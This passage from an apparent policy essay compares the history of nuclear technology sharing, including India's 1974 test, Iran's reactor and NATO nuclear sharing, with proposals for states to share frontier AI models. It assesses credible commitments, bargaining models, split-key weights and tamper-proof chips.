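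India promised both governments to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had a right to regular inspections. By 1964 India had also built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. An American company helped design the plant, which used a process the United States had made public. More than 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974.

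India's motive was its conflict with China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. American and Canadian officials warned India in 1970 and 1971 that a nuclear explosion would break its promises. On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

The Indian government called its nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion," of a kind that might one day help with mining or digging canals. A 2006 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment calls the test cheating, which seems fair given the warnings. But the United States had spent years promoting nuclear explosions for construction, which made India's excuse more plausible. The agreements had also not defined "peaceful" clearly enough to rule out such a test.

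Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor running until 2010. India had capable scientists and a nuclear-armed rival next door, so it would probably have built a bomb eventually without foreign help, but the reactor, the heavy water and the training saved it years of work.

### Iran before and after the revolution

The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 1957, four years after helping the Shah regain power. It supplied a five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which started in 1967. It also supplied about five kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to fuel the reactor, which was too little for a simple bomb. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

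In 1974 the Shah of Iran announced plans for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, about as much as twenty large reactors produce. A West German company began building reactors at Bushehr the next year, and Iranian students went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study nuclear engineering. American companies hoped to sell Iran reactors as well, but the American and Iranian governments spent years negotiating over whether Iran could extract plutonium from the used fuel. They had not completed a sale when the revolution overthrew the Shah in February 1979, so the new government inherited no American power reactors.

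The United States stopped supplying fuel, but the new government kept the Tehran reactor. It neglected the nuclear program at first and then revived it during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. Argentina redesigned the reactor to run on uranium enriched to a lower level and delivered the new fuel in 1993. Iran also used the reactor for secret experiments that produced tiny amounts of plutonium, and it admitted this to inspectors in 2003.

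The American reactor later gave Iran a reason to enrich uranium further. When the reactor's fuel ran low and talks about a foreign supply failed, Iran began enriching to 20 percent in 2010, saying the reactor needed it. Reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Iran's centrifuges came from a Pakistani smuggling network that used designs stolen in the Netherlands. American help therefore gave Iran experience and a pretext more than bomb material. In June 2025 the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

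A supplier can sometimes take back what it shared with a government before that government falls. In the spring of 1975, American engineers removed the fuel from a research reactor at Dalat, in South Vietnam, days before North Vietnamese forces took the city. They knew where all the fuel was and could fly it out. A supplier of model weights could not be sure of recovering them all, because the government might have kept another copy.

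Regimes also change for the better. Spain, Portugal, South Korea and Taiwan all became democracies after receiving nuclear technology, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In a second article from 2009, *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann used the same agreements to examine whether civilian nuclear help spreads nuclear weapons. Countries that received it were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, so Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof."

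Cause and effect may partly run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian agreements. The type of help may matter too. Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics who replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), had studied a much narrower group of transfers. In these, six suppliers gave twelve countries bomb designs, large amounts of bomb material, or help with plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. *Importing the Bomb* found that these sensitive transfers were an important cause of the spread of nuclear weapons.

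*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is the most direct challenge to the idea that civilian programs spread weapons. It compares countries with and without nuclear power reactors in each year from 1954 to 2000, and records when any started a weapons program. Among those that did, it also compares how many built a bomb.

| Outcome | With a nuclear energy program | Without one |
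|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The higher figure in the second row is only weak evidence for the usual fear, because it comes from about four weapons programs. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Richer, more industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. After allowing for this, Miller found that an energy program raised the odds of starting a weapons program by about 40 percent, which could easily be chance. A strong industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold. There are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect, but the data make a large one unlikely.

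According to Miller, nuclear energy programs might discourage countries from building weapons because they attract inspectors and spies and depend on foreign fuel and parts that suppliers can cut off. In 1975, for example, South Korea arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States warned that this would endanger American loans and reactor sales, and South Korea canceled the purchase in early 1976. Israel, North Korea and Syria avoided such pressure for a while by building secret reactors without an energy program.

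Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which were mostly what Atoms for Peace supplied, and India made its first bomb with plutonium from a research reactor. Miller's result therefore applies more to the power stations countries are buying today than to the aid of the 1950s. The evidence fits the view that civilian help made a bomb easier to build for governments that had a reason to want one, but seldom led governments to want one.

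Neither study counts the nuclear assistance that got countries to join the treaty. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) finds that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join nonproliferation agreements. The offers worked because, after India's test, most suppliers began to make joining a condition of receiving the technology.

### What the suppliers changed

India's test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so that a buyer could not get easier terms by going to a competitor. In 1978 the United States began requiring full-scope safeguards, which meant a recipient had to let inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The other suppliers adopted this rule in 1992, 18 years after the Indian test. Even full-scope safeguards cover only the facilities inspectors know about. Iraq had run a secret enrichment program while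 belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so in 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

Enrichment and plutonium extraction are harder to regulate because they have civilian uses but also produce bomb material. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of plants for either process to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked suppliers to stop selling them to any country that did not already have them, but the suppliers could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The United States then tried to get the same result country by country. The United Arab Emirates gave up both technologies in its 2009 agreement, which became known as the "Gold Standard." *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) places this among a growing number of proposals to limit the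 spread of fuel-making plants.

Strict conditions can also drive a buyer to another supplier. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, published a letter from nonproliferation experts supporting nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. They made the same argument about dependence as Miller, that American conditions and controls would make it harder for the kingdom to build weapons.

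The United States also made a large exception to its own rules in 2008, when it persuaded the other suppliers to let India buy nuclear technology although India had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that India got the benefits of membership without the drawbacks, and that the deal's real purposes were trade, defense ties and influence over Indian foreign policy. Iran, which had joined the treaty, was under UN sanctions at the time for refusing to stop enriching uranium.

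In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear states from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014. The rate fell from about one every four years to one in 24. Gheorghe argues that the spread slowed because the superpowers began cooperating to restrain sales, so buyers could no longer play suppliers against each other. Supplier cooperation probably deserves only part of the credit, because other things changed too, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the alliances that protected many countries.

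### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In *AI for Peace* (2019), Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at RAND, proposed a bargain like Eisenhower's: countries that accept inspections and limits on military AI would receive AI for farming and medicine. He acknowledges that India and Pakistan used technology from Atoms for Peace in their weapons programs, but thinks the program made the world safer by leading to inspections and the treaty.

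AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, partly because AI has no equivalent of bomb material. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few countries can make either, so suppliers can control who gets them. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms all weaken suppliers' control.

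Chips can still support a weaker version of the bargain, because few suppliers can make the best ones and recipients will need replacements within a few years. Model weights suit it much less well, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, whereas an inspector who weighs a stock of plutonium may find that some has been stolen.

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the AI governance researcher Robert Trager recommends an agreement on autonomous weapons similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few states would be allowed to develop the weapons, and states that gave them up would receive security guarantees. Trager accepts that the software is easy to copy, but he expects that only large organizations could build the hardware for a big drone swarm. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore stronger for drones than for hacking.

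Civilian and military material are also much easier to tell apart in the nuclear case. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs usually use about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. In a series of essays she co-wrote, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz points out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it has also found a way to attack the hospital. Hatz suggests basing agreements on dangerous abilities instead of hardware. Developers could continue until a test showed an ability that everyone had agreed in advance was too dangerous. This would give negotiators a specific limit to agree on, but discovering the ability would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

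A 2025 AI Frontiers article argued that AI is "not a weapon at all." That is true of most uses, but by 2026 the US government was restricting models because of how well they could hack. The article is more convincing on how the value of AI varies. Even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while an older AI model is usually only somewhat less useful than a new one. A supplier can therefore share last year's model at much lower risk, and losing a single model need not be as serious as losing a bomb.

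Misuse can also happen much faster with AI. A government that receives a powerful hacking model could use it against a neighbor the same day. India's reactor ran for 14 years before the 1974 test. The IAEA estimates that even a country with a stock of used fuel and the right equipment would need one to three months to turn the fuel into bomb parts, which leaves time to catch a violation and respond. That time helps only if suppliers act, and although Canada and the United States had years of warning about India, their main response before the test was to send written objections.

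The history of competition between nuclear suppliers applies to AI more directly than the physics does. The United States and the Soviet Union came to agree that they did not want many more nuclear states, though a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute reports that such cooperation has faltered. The United States and China have no similar agreement on AI, and Chinese open-weight models already let countries obtain AI without accepting American conditions.

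## What did nuclear sharing among allies achieve?

Atoms for Peace provided reactors and training. The United States eventually went further with its military allies by helping Britain improve its nuclear weapons and stationing bombs in other allied countries. Only an American president could release those bombs.

### Britain's exclusion, 1946 to 1958

In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' atomic work and not to use the bomb against any other country without each other's consent. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Roosevelt promised that full cooperation would continue after the war. But both agreements were secret, and most of the legislators who passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended this cooperation with Britain, knew nothing about them.

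A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. Britain tested an atomic bomb of about 25 kilotons in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb of 1.8 megatons in November 1957, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. In 1958 Congress loosened the law, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on July 3. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, the agreement covers weapons, submarine reactors and the reduction of nuclear threats.

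The 1958 law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. An ally therefore had to work on its own nuclear weapons, which American policy was meant to discourage, before it could get help. The United States changed the law partly because of the British hydrogen bomb and partly because Americans were worried about falling behind after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957.

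Excluding Britain probably delayed its bomb, but it also left the United States with no influence over how Britain built it. Britain could manage alone because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Few of the allies that lost access to American AI models in June 2026 could do the same, because they lack the chips.

Nuclear cooperation made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, write that British submarines draw their missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. A British prime minister can fire the missiles without American permission, but Britain would struggle to maintain them for long without American help. Kristensen and Korda report that people began to worry about this dependence in 2025 because President Trump was so unpredictable.

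### American bombs in Europe

The United States sent its first nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954, when NATO planners believed Soviet armies could overrun Western Europe. NATO leaders agreed in December 1957 to keep a stock of warheads there. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that allies could own the aircraft and missiles, but the warheads stayed in American custody until the US president released them in a war. The number of American warheads in Europe reached 7,300 in 1971, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

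At first, American control over the shared weapons was weaker than officials claimed. Britain hosted Thor missiles that needed two keys, a British one to start the launch and an American one to arm the warhead. According to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, little would have stopped the British from seizing the American key. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 found allied fighters loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier with a rifle.

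In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe. A locked weapon works only after someone enters a code, which the Americans keep. Both governments must therefore agree before a shared bomb is used, because the United States holds the code and the ally provides the aircraft and pilots. The ally's veto is weaker, though, because the United States has thousands of other weapons that it can fire alone.

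Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs were in Europe in January 2026, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain. The Aviationist (2026) considers their presence in Britain almost certain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more cautious. Its *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* describes a military transport flight in July 2025 from the American weapons depot in New Mexico straight to Lakenheath, which strongly suggests a nuclear cargo but doesn't prove one.

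Allies discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in 1966. Seven defense ministers attended its first meeting in April 1967. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and three other seats rotated every year. Every NATO member except France now belongs. The group covers plans, bases and exercises, but the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs, in NATO's words. In 1962, the American and British governments had promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed, but in a real war there might be no time.

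### The fleet that never sailed

The planning group replaced a much more ambitious idea, the Multilateral Force, which the United States proposed in December 1960. Allies would own and crew nuclear-armed vessels together. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 missiles, with sailors from several countries on each ship. The navies tried out a mixed crew on an American destroyer. The US government hoped the force would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear matters and keep it from seeking its own bomb.

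Few governments liked the plan. France saw it as a way to strengthen American leadership of NATO. Britain worried about German access to nuclear weapons and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, built mostly from existing British and American bombers and submarines. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss said the British proposal had sunk the original plan. Neither fleet was built.

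The Soviet government objected most strongly, because it thought the United States could lose its initial veto over firing. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would press the members to decide by majority instead. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko warned that the Soviet Union would treat the force as a hostile act.

In January 1966, President Johnson sent the Soviet premier a definition of nuclear proliferation that helped clarify what the two sides could accept. He wrote that nuclear weapons would spread if a country without them acquired its own, or gained the right or ability to fire them without the explicit agreement of an existing nuclear power. Under this definition, an ally could train pilots and discuss targets, as long as it could never fire the weapons without that agreement.

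In September 1966 American and Soviet negotiators in New York agreed on the central articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Americans accepted wording that ruled out the Multilateral Force. The Soviets dropped a ban on any "participation" in the control or use of nuclear weapons, which could have outlawed the existing arrangements. The treaty would restrict warheads but not aircraft or consultation. In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviets a written summary of how they read the text, and the Soviets did not object.

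West German leaders wanted to know what they would get in exchange. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told President Johnson that nobody expected shared weapons any longer, but that Germans needed to know what voice they would have in strategy. An American negotiator then went to Bonn to answer 12 detailed questions about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed it in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

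Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote this history, presents it as a success for patient diplomacy. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American threats to withdraw military protection did much to stop West Germany from seeking a bomb. Both explanations can be true, because a threat to withdraw protection works only on an ally that values it.

### Did sharing keep the number of arsenals down?

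In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By the end of 1975 only seven had built or tested one, and no NATO member had joined them since France in 1960. Sharing may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American pressure and the general promise to defend allies. A short briefing from ORG, a British research group, says only that "some argue" sharing prevented new arsenals.

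Later events suggest that the American promise of protection mattered more than the bombs stationed in allied countries. The United States removed its weapons from Greece in 2001, and Greece did not try to build its own. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Withdrawn From the United Kingdom* adds that Japan and South Korea relied on American nuclear protection without any such bombs in Asia. In the early 1970s, when South Korea still had American nuclear weapons on its soil, it started a secret bomb program after the United States withdrew a division of troops.

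Stationing bombs in Europe also never settled whether an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. The planning group let allies see and debate American plans, but the United States still made the final decision. France kept its own arsenal for this reason and left NATO's military command in 1966. Most other allies stayed and paid for aircraft and bases, so the arrangement gave them a stake in the alliance.

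### Dictatorships inside the alliance

NATO's nuclear arrangements were never limited to democracies. Portugal, a founding member of the alliance, was a dictatorship until 1974. Army officers ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and Turkish generals seized power in 1960 and again in 1980. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey through these periods of military rule, relying on its own guards and locks rather than on the character of the host government.

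Storing American nuclear bombs in allied countries carried risks when those countries were in crisis. When Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, American officials reportedly had the bombs taken off Turkish aircraft and moved warheads away from Greek missile sites. During the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, rebel fighter pilots refueled from tanker planes based at Incirlik, where the United States was thought to keep about 50 bombs. The Turkish government arrested the Turkish commander of the base and cut off the base's outside electricity for about a week. Nobody is known to have threatened the bombs. But their locks were designed to delay a thief, and a hostile government that held the base for months might have got past them or reused the bomb material.

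The bombs at least did not help these governments against their own citizens. Greece's military rulers could not use American warheads to identify students who were planning a protest. A language model can do that kind of work, so an AI supplier can't ignore how a government treats its people, even if the supplier keeps control of the weights.

### New sharing arrangements

Russia accused NATO in 2015 of breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty by training allied crews to use nuclear weapons. It now has a similar arrangement with Belarus, whose ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in December 2024 that his country held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda found extensive work on a likely storage site but no conclusive public images of warheads there as of January 2026. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* discusses the further legal question of whether a nuclear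 state may hand its weapons to an ally's soldiers once a war begins. The United States holds that the treaty would no longer apply then.

Authoritarian states may also share nuclear capabilities with each other. After Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact in September 2025, Pakistan's defense minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, though he also reportedly said the pact did not cover nuclear weapons.

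European governments have begun to plan for an American president who might not defend them. Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Macron offered to send nuclear-capable French jets to other European countries. Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists Britain, Germany, Poland and seven others as partners. Italy declined. By July one of these jets had visited a German air base (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

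French officials argue that their promise is easier to believe because their neighbors' safety matters more to France than to the United States. But France will keep full control of its weapons, and a minister from one partner country said the French would allow about as much participation as the Americans do. Macron also plans to build more warheads and stop publishing their number, which gives Russia a reason to expand its own forces. The subtitle of *Macron’s Nuclear Gamble* (2026) warns that French politics could undo the plan. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the plan can succeed only if the American arrangement continues. In June 2026 the US government was open to placing nuclear bombs in more countries, so Europe may have two overlapping systems for now.

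### What carries over to AI

American soldiers guard nuclear bombs at a Belgian base, and an American company could similarly run its model in a data center in Poland while keeping control of the weights. The parallel is fairly close, but the United States would notice if a host seized a bomb, while the company might never learn that a host had copied the weights.

Dual consent could suit rare and dangerous actions, such as removing a model's safeguards or using it to attack another country's networks, but it could not work for everyday use. NATO governments hope never to use their bombs, so locks that have kept them unusable for sixty years have done the host countries no harm. But AI would be useless to a hospital that needed a second government's approval for every request. If the supplier instead gives a general approval that it can cancel, it has power over the hospital. The United States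 never gained that kind of power over Belgian hospitals by guarding bombs in Belgium.

Consultation may be the easiest part of nuclear sharing to copy for AI. Allies could see test results early and discuss restrictions before they take effect. A consultative group could not have overruled the June 2026 order, but it would have given Britain and Canada a chance to object and their hospitals and banks some time to prepare. Allies had influence in the Nuclear Planning Group partly because NATO needed their bases and pilots. In AI, the Netherlands and Japan can bargain with their chipmaking equipment, but many other allies have much less to offer.

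A leading AI state could also offer its allies something like the nuclear guarantee, by promising to use its best models to defend their networks without giving them the models. Allies might find this promise easier to believe than the nuclear one, because repairing a Danish power company's software would not put New York at risk of a nuclear strike. But they would not get the economic benefits of using the models themselves.

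The Soviet Union accepted nuclear sharing because American custody of the weapons addressed its main fear, that West Germany would gain control of them. Chinese leaders worry more about the United States than about its allies. American custody of AI in Europe or Japan might reassure them that the allies could not misuse it, but it would leave the strongest systems with the government they fear most.

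## What would make a promise to share AI credible?

A state that accepts AI from a stronger rival depends on the rival's promises to keep supplying the AI, to share the gains it makes later, and not to use its best systems to dominate the recipient. The rival has less to lose by breaking these promises as its lead grows, so the recipient needs more than the rival's good intentions.

### How much risk of a cut-off can a deal survive?

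In the earlier bargaining example, sharing kept the laggard's chance of winning a later war at 0.4, and peace was possible as long as that chance was at least one third. A cut-off would return the chance to 0.1. If the laggard thinks a cut-off has probability q, its expected chance of winning is 0.4 − 0.3q. This is at least one third only if q is below about 22 percent.

That limit applies to the total risk over the life of the deal, so a risk of 2.5 percent a year would reach it in ten years. The limit also assumes that the leader concedes everything at stake today. If the leader keeps a tenth of it, the limit falls to 11 percent. In June 2026 the US government cut off its allies from two models, and in September it cut off British safety testers, so a Chinese planner would find it hard to believe that the risk is as low as 2.5 percent a year.

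A deal can work despite a higher risk of a cut-off if the cut-off would do less damage. For example, the laggard might have an open-weight model to fall back on, or a copy of the leader's model that nobody can take back.

| Laggard's chance of winning after a cut-off | Highest risk of a cut-off it can accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| One third or more | Any |

A leader with a poor reputation may find it easier to improve the laggard's fallback than to convince it that no cut-off will come.

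### A bargain the laggard can enforce

No court can make a great power keep its word, so the other side must be able to punish it for breaking a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model in *The IAEA Solution* to examine when a laggard in AI could punish the leader for breaking a deal. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to have appeared.

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one of them starts ahead. Each period has three steps:

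1. Each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough to "transformative" AI, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The state that gets there first benefits in every later period, the other loses in every later period, and the race is over.
3. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give the other.

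Ordinary discoveries are useful too. A state gets the full benefit of one that only it has, but half the benefit if both states have it, so the leader loses something by sharing.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader fails to share one, or if the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology but gives up its own attempt at the breakthrough.

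Sometimes the bargain holds only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both states keep the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has so little to fear from a race that it stops sharing. This happens when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up racing even if the leader shares nothing.

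The stakes also have to be high. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no gap makes the promise credible in this example, because the leader isn't worried enough about losing to share. The model can't show whether the United States and China are in the range where the promise would be credible, since nobody knows how to convert a few months' lead and a ninefold advantage in computing power into a number of discoveries.

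Cash payments can fail where sharing works. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race but shares no technology, the gap widens with every discovery. Eventually the laggard will be too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it will start racing again just before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it will stop paying a step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the deal never starts. A single large payment at the start is no better, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can work if discoveries are rare, because the gap then grows slowly, but discoveries in AI are not rare.

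Hosted access has much the same weakness as cash. Stafford and Trager mention such access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. But a country that has only used a model over the internet may be little better at building one, and it falls further behind as the leader's research continues.

The laggard may also be unable to see what the leader has discovered. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive this if the leader hands over one advance on a fixed schedule. The bargain can still end if the leader's research stalls and it has nothing left to hand over, because the laggard can't tell this bad luck from cheating.

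### What the model leaves out

For this question, the model's most important omission is what happens after the breakthrough, when neither state has any further moves. Under the bargain, the leader always reaches the breakthrough first. In the numerical example, it has a 4 percent chance of doing so each period, so the laggard can expect about 25 periods of shared technology before its losses begin. The threat to resume the race can therefore support a promise to keep sharing until the breakthrough, but it can't support a promise not to dominate afterward, because the race will be over.

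Stafford and Trager's model also leaves out war and sabotage. A laggard that can attack has an alternative to racing, so it may reject a bargain that the model predicts it would accept. The model has only two states, and they can't choose how much to spend on research or how carefully to work.

Another simplification is that either state can respond to a broken promise at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a response takes when two powers have agreed to pause. In its illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months, because its computing power would have kept growing. The deal stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Gan assumes that a leader that secretly resumed would need a year to gain a decisive advantage. If more computing power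 shortens that time too, the deal could end sooner.

### Treaties, laws and shares

A treaty to share AI is possible today, but a government could later leave it. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to block the other's retaliation. This was close to a promise not to dominate, and it lasted thirty years. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

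An AI treaty could include a similar notice period. A recipient that keeps its access for six months after a warning has time to find another supplier or restart its own research while it is still fairly strong.

Domestic law can make it harder for a government to leave an agreement. Since 2023, a US statute has barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Congress could also require the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and consult partners before it restricts a model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate for terms like these. But a later Congress could repeal such laws, and a president could claim an emergency to get around them. Private contracts offer even less protection. In June 2026, most customers had no contractual remedy because the government had ordered the developer to stop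 service.

Shares in AI companies could give other countries part of the later gains, but only while the companies' home governments allow it. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and they could freeze a shareholding too. Dividends, like cash in Stafford and Trager's model, also do little to help the recipient catch up. A country leading in AI could go further and deposit money with a third country, which it would forfeit if it cut off a partner. That might deter a cut-off over a trade dispute, but losing the deposit would matter little to a government that expected to dominate the world economy.

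### Data centers on a partner's soil

A country that hosts a data center can seize the machines, but it may gain little if the weights are encrypted and the developer holds the keys. It would also still need chips, repairs and software from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security finding that national data centers mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. In June 2026, customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the order applied to the developer, not the owner of the machines.

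Hosting would be a better guarantee if the leader needed the foreign machines for its own work. Uppsala University (2026) describes progress in distributed training, which lets data centers in different countries work on the same training run. If an American model depended on data centers in Sweden and Japan, cutting off those countries would also interrupt American research. So far, distributed training is possible only on a small scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

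### Split weights and shared off-switches

Partners could also set up the model so that the leader can't run it without them. The simplest way is to encrypt the weights and split the key, for example so that any three of five countries can unlock the model together. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. But computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy the decrypted weights.

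A more ambitious method divides the model so that each partner runs one part on its own computers. *Shared Model Governance* presents this as an alternative to computing on encrypted data, which is impractical for large models. A partner might retrain the missing parts, so the method's security depends on how hard that is. The leader may also have kept a complete copy from the original training. The partners could rule that out only by training the model together from the start, and no public frontier model has been built this way.

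A shared off-switch makes the leader's promises more credible only if it controls the leader's own chips. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits on each chip need a new electronic license at regular intervals, and the chip stops working without it. Several governments would have to sign each license, so any of them could stop the leader's chips by refusing to sign if the leader threatened it or cut off its access to the shared AI.

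The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose five states are asked to sign, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing in a given year, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chips have a 23 percent chance of stopping that year. If three signatures are enough, the chance is about 0.1 percent, but the leader and two allies can then ignore a laggard's objection.

Ansari rates such technologies on a four-step scale. Hardware off-switches get the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D." Joint cryptographic control of training runs by several governments gets the lowest, "speculative," because nobody has built a prototype. Even a working off-switch would not cover older chips, and the leading state could secretly make new chips without one. The political obstacle may be greater, since few governments would let a rival shut down computers that their hospitals and armed forces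 rely on.

### Chips that hold a model the giver cannot withdraw

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are designs for the kind of sealed chip described earlier. In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks everything that goes in or out. A tamper-proof case surrounds both. The leader encrypts its model so that only particular chips in the recipient's country can open it. If anyone breaks into the case, the device erases its keys and can destroy the chip.

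Whether the leader could still switch the model off depends on how the devices handle updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices might stop working unless they install new firmware every few months to fix security flaws. If the leader alone could approve the updates, it could end the recipient's access by refusing one. The devices would need some uses that no later update could block.

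The recipient must also trust that the leader has not hidden a backdoor in the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two control processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build the protective case for the other's chips. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, and 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The leader has a harder problem, because a recipient that broke into a single device might get the whole model.

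No FlexHEG yet exists that two hostile states could trust. Commercial chips already have some simpler security features, but Ansari finds that these fall well short of protecting a chip from a state that has it in its own laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security (2026)*, a set of security guidelines, notes that buyers must request such features before the chipmaker finalizes its design. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common. If serious work had begun in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees.

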